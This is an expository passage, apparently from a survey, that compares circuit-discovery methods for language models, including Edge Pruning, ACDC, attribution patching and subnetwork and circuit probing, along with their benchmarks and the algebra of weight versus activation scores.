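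On the single-template and pronoun tasks, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods at moderate circuit sizes and slightly better at small ones. It was much better on the other two tasks. With 30 templates, its circuit with 98.8% of edges removed was as faithful as ACDC's with 96.8% removed, so it needed 2.65 times fewer edges. The researchers suggest that the easier tasks have so little variety that one-edge-at-a-time estimates are good enough.

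The next table shows how the methods handle more data, on the 30-template task with 96.6% of edges removed. Lower divergence is better.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

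Edge Pruning's runtime hardly changes as the dataset grows because the number of training steps is fixed. EAP did not improve with more data, so its errors are not due to too small a sample.

The researchers also tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known because the Tracr compiler built their weights from short programs. One program reverses a list, and the other computes the share of x's among the tokens seen so far. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

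The largest test used CodeLlama-13B on expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The researchers looked for one circuit using prompts that gave an instruction and another using prompts that gave three worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, each less than 0.04% of the total. With an instruction, the circuit scored 79.25% and the full model 82%. With worked examples, the circuit scored 87.25% and the full model 89.25%.

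The two circuits shared 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the smaller one. Two random sets of those sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. The shared edges alone scored 72.5% with an instruction and 68.25% with examples, on a task where guessing gets about 50%. So the two prompting styles seem to rely on much of the same circuitry, plus some specific to each. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, and more than a thousand edges is still far too many to inspect by eye. The researchers could interpret only a small region, in which one head reads a value next to "and" or "or" and a later head collects the result.

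### Scores that depend on the ablation

Faithfulness scores shift with the ablation method, for which Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model

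None of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices as another.

They then rescored the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had replaced whole nodes with average activations at particular token positions, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Ablating edges instead, with the same positions and averages, fits the published diagram better but raised the typical score well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from a corrupted input instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position.

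The score even depends on whether the average over prompts is taken before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model gives the right name a lead of 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit gives it a lead of 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave the higher score for the real circuit. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves nothing like the model.

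The compiled programs show why no single ablation setting is correct. In the program that counts x's, one edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its activation with one from another input of the same length changes nothing, so by that test the edge does not belong in the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the position information, so by that test it does. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth but ran their search methods with corrupted inputs, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, ACDC and both rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Edge Pruning's exact recovery also depended on matching the ablations, since Bhaskar and colleagues switched to zero ablation for those programs.

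It is best to decide what the task includes before choosing an ablation. Replacing activations with zeros is suitable when the circuit should include the parts that make GPT-2 produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps those parts running and isolates the choice between names. Researchers should also test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and report the spread of scores across prompts along with the average.

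### Different edges, same behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation, pruning can find different circuits for the same task. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times per task with different random starting points. The circuits had nearly the same size and faithfulness, but any two typically shared only 50 to 70% of the edges found in either one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with ACDC on a task with a single rule. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and drew three fresh samples for each. They found 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Nearly all of the circuits worked. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing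 any circuit left accuracy at or near zero.

The diagrams were only weak evidence that the models handle rare and common tokens differently. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from two samples of the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

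Tests of function suggested the opposite. When the researchers added the edges unique to one band to the core that all bands shared, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band those edges came from. A circuit's performance on another sample from the same band was also within 2% of its performance on the sample it came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable edge sets, and that small differences in the data determine which one.

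To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The finding for the copying task still covers only edges between whole components, not token positions or finer features inside a component.

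The problem is harder to see because many studies score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in it, including many connections that the search discarded. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions scored about 12% when the researchers kept only those edges, and about 97% under the looser rule.

Repeating the search on fresh samples and keeping the edges that recur in most runs raised accuracy by about five points here. In models with more than 70 million weights, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the performance of the full circuits. A claim that two circuits are different mechanisms also needs a test of each circuit on the other's inputs. The masks on RoBERTa's weights were similarly ambiguous, since two masks with little overlap restored much the same skill on SST-2.

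### Errors in the gradient estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the gradient approximation goes wrong. If patching changes an activation a by δ, the error in the estimate is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + (a smaller third-order term)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. It describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Some earlier fixes used only the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Most of the error therefore arises downstream of the patched component.

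Their correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. It needs one extra backward pass, without building the full matrix H. A single correction is not enough for large changes. In the toy sigmoid case, it raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10, while the true value is 0.88. Dividing the path into four steps and correcting each one gives 0.95.

They tested this on 14 combinations of model and task, with exact activation patching as the reference. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

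| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

Integrated gradients took too much compute to use on the larger models because the researchers ran it separately for each head. EAP-IG avoids this problem by covering all edges at once. The correction works well for naming tasks, except where the change is so large that one step overshoots. For factual recall, errors stayed above 30% with every method, so anyone studying it should confirm the leading candidates by patching them.

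The reliability score |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|) takes little compute and helps identify unreliable gradient estimates. It compares the term missing from the estimate with the estimate itself. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. False alarms matter little if the response is a more careful calculation. For GPT-2 on the naming task, correcting only flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. One flagged component, a head that detects repeated names, ranked 7th by exact patching, 27th by the gradient estimate and 12th after correction.

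### Which methods lead the benchmarks

No method leads on every measure. The main benchmark is MIB, which covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on tasks that include naming, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Its scores combine faithfulness over many circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) defines the two scores. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1, where zero is best. Faithfulness above 1 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

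Arad and colleagues reported on a 2025 competition with three teams. The table shows three of the model-task pairs, with CPR before the slash and CMD after it.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
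| Average of four methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with better edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Averaging three EAP variants with Edge Pruning gave the best CPR, though its team entered only these three pairs. The last row comes from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which kept the EAP-IG scores but built the circuit from them differently. One step drops edges whose effect changes sign when the data is resampled. The method had strong CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for plain EAP-IG. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, which replaces integrated gradients with a modified backward pass, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

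The newest methods learn which components to patch. MAttr, the method of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), trains by patching everything outside the circuit. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, patches sets of heads inside the circuit. It starts with large sets and shrinks them, so it can find heads that matter only in combination. On 12 MIB pairs, MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. JuntaLearner had a much better (lower) CMD, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. Both methods' circuits consist of whole components, whereas EAP-IG circuits made of edges averaged about 0.07 in the 2025 competition. The test data differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the new methods have overtaken edge-level ones on CMD.

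Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured necessity, which MIB's scores leave out. In GPT-2 small, patching the heads that normally copy the name reduced performance by only 0.14, because their backups took over, while patching the backups reduced it by 0.74. A ranking by single patches would put the backups first. When the researchers held later heads at their clean values so that they could not compensate, the order reversed, with reductions of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

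Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model did about as well as exact patching of each head, when the exact ranking kept the sign of each effect. Its advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97. The same experiments showed a problem with EAP-IG that cannot be found by measuring faithfulness. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest destroyed the target behaviour on most tasks, but on three of the five it damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. Many of those heads were general-purpose heads that the model uses across tasks.

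## Subnetwork probing and circuit probing: weight masks inside one frozen model

Grafting requires a pretrained and a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Other methods mask the weights of a single trained model, so a researcher can look for an ability without knowing how training changed the weights. They set the discarded weights to zero, since there is no earlier model to take replacements from.

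### Probing by removing weights

Ordinary probing tests whether a model's activations encode some property, such as each word's part of speech. A researcher freezes the model and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. High accuracy is hard to interpret because a classifier with enough weights may learn the task on its own.

Cao and colleagues proposed subnetwork probing to reduce this problem. The model's weights φ stay frozen, and training decides which to keep. The only new weights are in a small output layer that turns the model's final vectors into labels. The training minimizes

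(1/|D|) Σ_(x,y) E[ L( f(x; φ ⊙ z), y ) ] + λ · (1/d) Σ_i P(z_i ≠ 0)

where D is a set of labelled examples, f is the model with its output layer, L is the loss on the correct label y, z is a hard concrete mask with d entries, and the last term is the usual sparsity penalty. Nothing in the formula asks the masked model to behave like the full one.

The researchers tested subnetwork probing on BERT with three tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, and recognizing named entities such as people and places. The mask had one entry per neuron. They compared it with an MLP probe, a classifier with one hidden layer and about 1.2 million weights. They also ran both probes on a BERT whose layers had been reset to random values, and on one whose word embeddings were random too. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

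| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependencies, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependencies, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Entities, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Entities, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask scored higher than the MLP on the trained model in every task. The evidence that it learns less from random models is more mixed. On those models, it scored far lower than the MLP only for entities with everything reset, and it scored slightly higher on parts of speech. But the gap between trained and random models was wider for the mask in all six comparisons.

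The researchers also compared the probes at equal complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down what each probe learned. A mask entry takes one bit. An MLP weight takes more, but they allowed for as little as one. BERT has 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so a mask takes 72 bits with one entry per matrix and about 55,000 with one per neuron. The mask was more accurate at every complexity compared. On parts of speech and dependencies, it still did well with 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000.

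To find where BERT holds each kind of information, they raised λ as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned model, then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer. Part-of-speech weights were concentrated in the earliest layers, followed by those for dependencies and then entities. In the model with reset layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly. An earlier study had found the same order by training classifiers on each layer's activations, so the two methods agreed, at least at the level of whole layers.

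### From a weight mask to a component mask

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) adapted subnetwork probing to find circuits. It removed the output layer and replaced the loss on correct labels with the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, so the subnetwork had to match the full model's behaviour. It also masked activations instead of weights, replacing the masked activations with corrupted ones.

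The last change matters because a corrupted activation varies with the input, so no fixed setting of the component's output weights would produce it. If the replacement value were zero, the two kinds of mask would be nearly equivalent, because multiplying a component's output weights by z has the same effect as multiplying its activation by z. The modified method produces a mask over components, and an edge counts as part of the circuit if the mask keeps the components at both ends.

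Conmy and colleagues compared this method with ACDC, their edge-by-edge search, on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method recovers every edge of the known circuit before adding any wrong ones. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.87 against the mask method's 0.82 on the "Mary and John" task, and 0.85 against 0.81 on the greater-than task. When both methods optimized the task's own measure, such as how strongly the model favors the right name over the wrong one, the mask method scored higher, 0.71 to 0.59 on the first task and 0.81 to 0.46 on the second. Conmy and colleagues called the results mixed and warned that the hand-found circuits may contain errors.

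Subnetwork probing did less well in a test on scrambled models. The researchers shuffled a trained model's weights, which should destroy any circuit, and used each method to search for a subnetwork that behaved like the original model. Subnetwork probing made some progress, especially with zero activations, which suggests that it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to implement known circuits, so they didn't have to rely on uncertain hand-found ones. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat the component mask (p ≈ 0.0004). This result doesn't count against learned masks in general, since Mueller and colleagues later found in the MIB benchmark that mask learning and gradient-based attribution were the best approaches to locating circuits.

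*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, which learns a mask over weights and a mask over edges together. Its training loss also pushes the discarded part of the model towards random guessing, so the search favours circuits that are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Searching for a variable instead of a task

A mask that preserves accuracy on a task doesn't show what the surviving weights compute. In circuit probing, introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), the researcher first chooses an intermediate variable that the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The method then searches one attention or MLP layer for the neurons that compute that variable. It defines a neuron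 as a column of one of the layer's weight matrices, so attention layers have neurons too.

If a group of neurons computes the variable, the vectors it adds to the residual stream should cluster by the variable's value. All singular subjects should give similar vectors, and plural subjects should give a different set. For a batch of b examples with masked layer outputs v_1, …, v_b and labels y_1, …, y_b, the training loss is

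−(1/b) Σ_i [ Σ_(j: y_j = y_i) e^(s(v_i, v_j)) / Σ_k e^(s(v_i, v_k)) ] + λ Σ_n m_n

where s is cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones), j and k run over the other examples, and m is the mask. The fraction is the share of example i's similarity that comes from examples with the same label. Suppose i has one neighbour with its label and two with another. If all the vectors point the same way, the fraction is 1/3. If the two labels point in opposite directions, it rises to e/(e + 2e⁻¹) = 0.79.

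The mask entries are sigmoids that become steeper after every epoch until they act as on-off switches. To test the resulting circuit, Lepori and colleagues store one of its output vectors for each value of the variable, then check whether its outputs on held-out inputs are closest to the vector for the correct value. They also remove only the circuit from the layer and see how the model's answers change.

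### Two ways to compute a² − b²

The clearest test used a one-layer transformer trained to compute (a² − b²) mod 113 for a and b from 0 to 112. Because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model could either square the inputs and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Both methods give the same results, so you can't tell from correct answers alone which one the model uses.

Lepori and colleagues ran circuit probing for each of the four possible intermediate variables. The table shows the results for the attention layer, along with those of causal abstraction, an activation-based method.

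| | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-vector accuracy of the circuit | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of weights in the circuit | 53.3% | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Model's accuracy after removing the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate of causal abstraction | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The model squares its inputs and subtracts. For a + b and a − b, the sparsity penalty left an empty mask because keeping neurons brought no benefit. The 99% for a² is also stronger evidence than it looks, because every nonzero square mod 113 comes from two inputs, such as 4 and 109. A layer that only passed on the identity of a would match the stored vector about half the time. To reach 99%, the layer has to produce nearly the same output for both inputs.

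Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by changing one of its variables inside the model and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Lepori and colleagues used boundless distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the activations that hold a variable and replaces their contents with those from another input. For example, if the model uses a², then giving a run with a = 5 and b = 3 the value of a² from a run with a = 7 should change its answer to 49 − 9 = 40. If the model uses a + b, copying a + b from a run with a = 7 and b = 3 should change the answer to 10 × 2 = 20. The swaps produced the predicted answer almost every time for the squares and almost never for the sum or difference.

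Further training supported the same conclusion, as the model learned to compute a² faster than a new model did but learned a + b more slowly. Other activation methods did less well. Amnesic probing erases a variable from the activations and measures how much performance drops. Erasing the squares cut accuracy to 1.8%, but erasing the sum or the difference, which the model doesn't compute, also cut it to about 35%.

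The masks and causal abstraction agree on which variables the attention layer computes. Causal abstraction did not test individual neurons, so the agreement doesn't extend to them. A circuit with more than half of the weights is also a loose localization.

### Shared and separate steps

In the next experiment, a model learned two tasks. Task 1 depended on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and task 2 on a mod 29 and c mod 23. Circuit probing and causal abstraction again found the same variables, with causal abstraction succeeding on 93 to 94% of swaps. The researchers then tested whether the model uses one set of weights for a mod 29 in both tasks and separate weights for b mod 31 and c mod 23. The table shows accuracy on both tasks after they removed each circuit.

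| Circuit removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a mod 29, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b mod 31, needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c mod 23, needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the shared variable ruined both tasks, whichever task was used to find it. Removing a variable that only one task needs hurt that task much more, but the other task also got worse, so the separation is only partial. The circuits for b and c overlapped almost completely in the attention layer's output matrix. The researchers noticed this overlap first, then removed weights only from the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values. Amnesic probing showed no separation because every erasure left both tasks below 5%.

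A third model, trained on (a² + b) mod 113, shows why a removal test should be paired with the clustering test. The task doesn't require b², and the circuit for b² scored 54.9% on the clustering test, close to the 50% expected from a layer that only identifies b. Removing this circuit still destroyed the model's accuracy, which alone would have suggested that the model computes b². Causal abstraction found no sign that it does. Linear classifiers trained on the activations were also misleading, because they could read off b² perfectly.

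### Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues then searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that computes whether the subject is singular or plural. They used sentence openings with a distracting noun before the verb, such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". The clearest circuit was in the attention block of layer 6, counting from zero. Removing it sharply reduced the model's ability to choose the right verb, including in sentences with two distracting nouns, which the search had not used. Removing the same number of random neurons from outside the circuit did no harm. The same block contained a largely separate circuit for matching pronouns to nouns, as in "the consultants injured themselves".

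In the larger GPT-2 medium, the method found a pronoun circuit in layer 7 but no verb circuit whose removal had much effect. Several layers may compute the subject's number redundantly, so removing any one circuit changes little. Lepori and colleagues therefore say that circuit probing can show that a real-world model performs a computation but can't yet show that it doesn't.

Causal abstraction gave no result to compare with in GPT-2, because it requires a complete description of how the input leads to the answer, including how the variables combine. Nobody can write such a description for ordinary language modelling. The evidence that the two methods agree therefore comes from small arithmetic models.

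### Why the two methods could agree

In the arithmetic experiments, both methods tested the same named variable in the same layer. The clustering loss rewards a mask only if the surviving neurons separate the values of a². A mask trained only for correct answers could keep any set of weights that produced them, so it would not show whether the model squares or multiplies. A linear classifier trained with the same clustering loss mostly performed poorly, so the loss alone does not explain the success, and the choice of what to mask also matters. Because the variable must be named in advance, the search can't find one that nobody has thought of.

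The main objection is that the removal test shows the role of a² only if the removed neurons do nothing else. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that neurons usually serve several functions, but reply that the sparsity penalty keeps circuits small and that earlier work found sparse circuits to be surprisingly specialized. This reply is weak for the arithmetic model, where the circuits for a² and −b² each contain about 53% of the weights and so must share some. It is stronger for GPT-2, where the random removals show that the damage was specific to the circuit.

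A related problem is that computations may not divide up neuron by neuron. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that masks with values between zero and one favour parts that line up with single neurons or weights. If a computation is spread thinly across many neurons, no choice of neurons will isolate it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that methods such as subnetwork probing fit one mask to a whole dataset and then use that mask as the ablation. It predicts that such masks would probably fail an adversarial test, in which the researcher chooses the most damaging ablation.

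### A subnetwork that outperforms its model

Kumon and Yanaka used subnetwork probing to ask whether a model that generalizes badly contains a part that generalizes well. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested the models on sentences where such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

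| Task and position of the phrase | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

These gains should be read cautiously, because the masks were trained on the type of sentence that the full model got wrong. The scores come from other sentences of that type, but the masks had already been fitted to favour the right patterns. The search also had far more freedom than it did with the neuron masks on BERT, because it made a separate on-off choice for each weight and kept roughly 50 to 70% of the weights in most layers. Still, in translation, the subnetwork for indirect objects kept improving as the model trained while the full model barely improved, so the gains must depend partly on something that training had put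 in the weights.

Kumon and Yanaka next erased grammatical information from the activations to see what the subnetworks relied on. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases brought accuracy on indirect objects close to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects lowered accuracy much less, although a model that followed the grammatical rules should have failed without it. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on a shortcut, which the translation model learned early in training. The mask had found weights that gave the right answers, but it took the activation experiment to show that those weights did not rely on grammar alone.

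## Why weight scores and activation scores can disagree

A researcher who has both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model can score a component by copying either its weights or its activation from one model to the other. The two scores often favour different components, as Sun and colleagues found for instruction following, but both can be correct. The algebra of a single linear layer shows why.

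### One linear layer

Suppose a layer computes a = Wx, where x is its input from the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW. It usually changes earlier layers too, so on the same text the input changes from x to x + Δx. Let F be the score of interest, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The gradient g is the rate at which F changes with each entry of a in the pretrained model. For a vector v, gᵀv is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and v.

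Grafting the layer's weights into the pretrained model leaves its input at x, so a changes by ΔWx. For small changes, F then changes by about

weight score = gᵀΔWx

Multiplying each weight's change by its gradient and summing the products gives the same number, because the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is g_i · x_j.

Cross-model activation patching inserts the whole fine-tuned activation, (W + ΔW)(x + Δx). Subtracting the pretrained activation Wx gives

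activation score = gᵀ(ΔWx + WΔx + ΔWΔx)

The activation score is the weight score plus gᵀ(W + ΔW)Δx, which the layer inherits from upstream. The two scores agree when Δx is zero, as it is for the earliest layer that fine-tuning changed. At that layer, a graft and a patch produce exactly the same activation, so the agreement doesn't depend on the approximation. The scores also agree when the inherited part has no effect on F. Otherwise they differ, and the inherited part can be negative. If a layer's weight change repairs damage from an earlier layer, its weight score can be high while its activation score is close to zero.

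Within-model patching compares two inputs to one model:

within-model score = gᵀW(x_clean − x_corrupted)

Here W and g belong to whichever model the researcher patches, and ΔW does not appear as a separate term. In the fine-tuned model the matrix is W + ΔW, but the score doesn't separate the original weights from the fine-tuning change. A head that fine-tuning never changed can therefore get the highest score.

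This method can also miss a weight change. Suppose x has two entries. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted text. Fine-tuning changes W from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which raises the activation by 1 on both texts. With g = 1 the weight score is 1, but the within-model score is 1 both before and after fine-tuning. A change to a bias cancels in the same way because it adds the same amount on every input.

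The two scores can also disagree because a model uses the same weights at every token position t. The full weight score is therefore a sum over positions, Σ_t g_tᵀΔWx_t, while a patch can target one position. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) also target specific positions, by using fine-tuned weights at some and pretrained weights at others. They prefer weights because patching an activation overwrites what earlier layers wrote there, so a researcher can't tell whether a component extracts a fact or only passes it along.

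### Three networks with two weights

Three tiny networks, all with input x = 1, show how far the scores can diverge. Two are chains, in which the first component computes a₁ = w₁x and the second computes the output, y = a₂ = w₂a₁. The third is parallel, with a₁ = w₁x, a₂ = w₂x and y = min(1, a₁ + a₂). Grafts and patches go into the pretrained network.

| Network and change in (w₁, w₂) | y before | y after | Graft w₁ | Graft w₂ | Graft both | Patch a₁ | Patch a₂ |
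|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, (0.1, 1) to (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain, (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Parallel, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, only the first weight in a chain, w₁, changes. Grafting w₁ restores the output, since 1 × 1 = 1, but grafting w₂ does nothing because its value was already 1. Patching either activation restores the output, because a₂ already includes the effect of w₁. In the formula, the second component therefore has ΔW = 0 but an activation score of 0.9, all of which comes from the change in w₁.

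Testing necessity doesn't distinguish the two activations either, because putting the pretrained a₁ or a₂ into the fine-tuned network lowers y to 0.1. Resetting the weights does distinguish them, because resetting w₁ lowers y to 0.1 and resetting w₂ leaves it at 1.

Suppose y is the product of two weights in a chain, and fine-tuning raises each weight from 0.1 to 1, so y gains 0.99. Grafting either weight alone raises y only to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which recovers 9% of the gain. Most of the gain, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, appears only when both changes are present. Resetting either weight in the fine-tuned network also brings y down to 0.1, which loses 91% of the gain. Each weight therefore scores low on a test of sufficiency but high on a test of necessity. This is the weight version of the circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda in which a component needs two signals at once.

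The first-order weight scores are 0.09 each, and their sum, 0.18, misses 82% of the gain. Each score exactly equals the gain from grafting that weight alone, so testing grafts one at a time would not reveal the problem. Averaging the gradient over the path from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, as EAP-IG does between two inputs, corrects the total. As both weights rise from 0.1 to 1, the gradient for each averages 0.55, so each scores 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, and the two scores sum to the full gain of 0.99. A learned mask can also find the pair, because once it includes w₁, the score for w₂ rises from 0.09 to 0.9.

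Sun and colleagues tested their first-order weight scores on real models by comparing them with exact grafts of single components. The two methods agreed on 66 to 68% of the top 20 attention heads. For the top 1,000 neurons they agreed on 80% in Llama-3.2-3B but only 49% in Llama-2-13B. The approximation is useful despite the lower accuracy because it took 28 seconds, while grafting every neuron of Llama-2-13B separately took about 20 days on three RTX 4090 GPUs. Because the test covers only grafts of single components, it can't show how much of a skill depends on several changes together.

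In the parallel network, the two weights do the same job. Either is sufficient and neither is necessary, because resetting one leaves the other to keep y at 1. Two masks of size one therefore work equally well but share no weights. A sparsity penalty doesn't favor either mask, so the result of the search depends on its starting point. Gradient scores are also misleading here. At the pretrained weights, each change scores 1, so the total is twice the real gain. At the fine-tuned weights, each change scores 0 because the sum has passed the cap and the slope is zero.

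Weight and activation scores agree in this network because neither component feeds the other. But a researcher who ran each search once could get w₁ from the weights and a₂ from the activations and might wrongly conclude that the methods disagree.

Real models can also do the same task with different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in the "Mary and John" task, and penalized each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each picked the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give.

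However, GPT-2 is not simply a large parallel network. When Chen and colleagues removed one of these circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

### Three replacement values, three questions

The disagreements above come partly from what each method substitutes for the weight or activation it removes. The next table applies the three usual replacement values to the chain in which only w₁ changed, starting from the fine-tuned network with y = 1. The corrupted input is x = 0.5.

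| Replacement value | What it tests | y after replacing component 1 | y after replacing component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether the model can do without the component | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained weight | Whether the component's weight change carries the skill | 0.1 | 1 |
| Corrupted activation | Whether the component carries what differs between the two inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only replacing a weight with its pretrained value distinguishes the component that learned something from the one that passes it on. For the same reason, this replacement gives w₂ a score of zero, even though the network cannot work without w₂. A mask based on this replacement shows what fine-tuning changed and may omit much of what the skill depends on.

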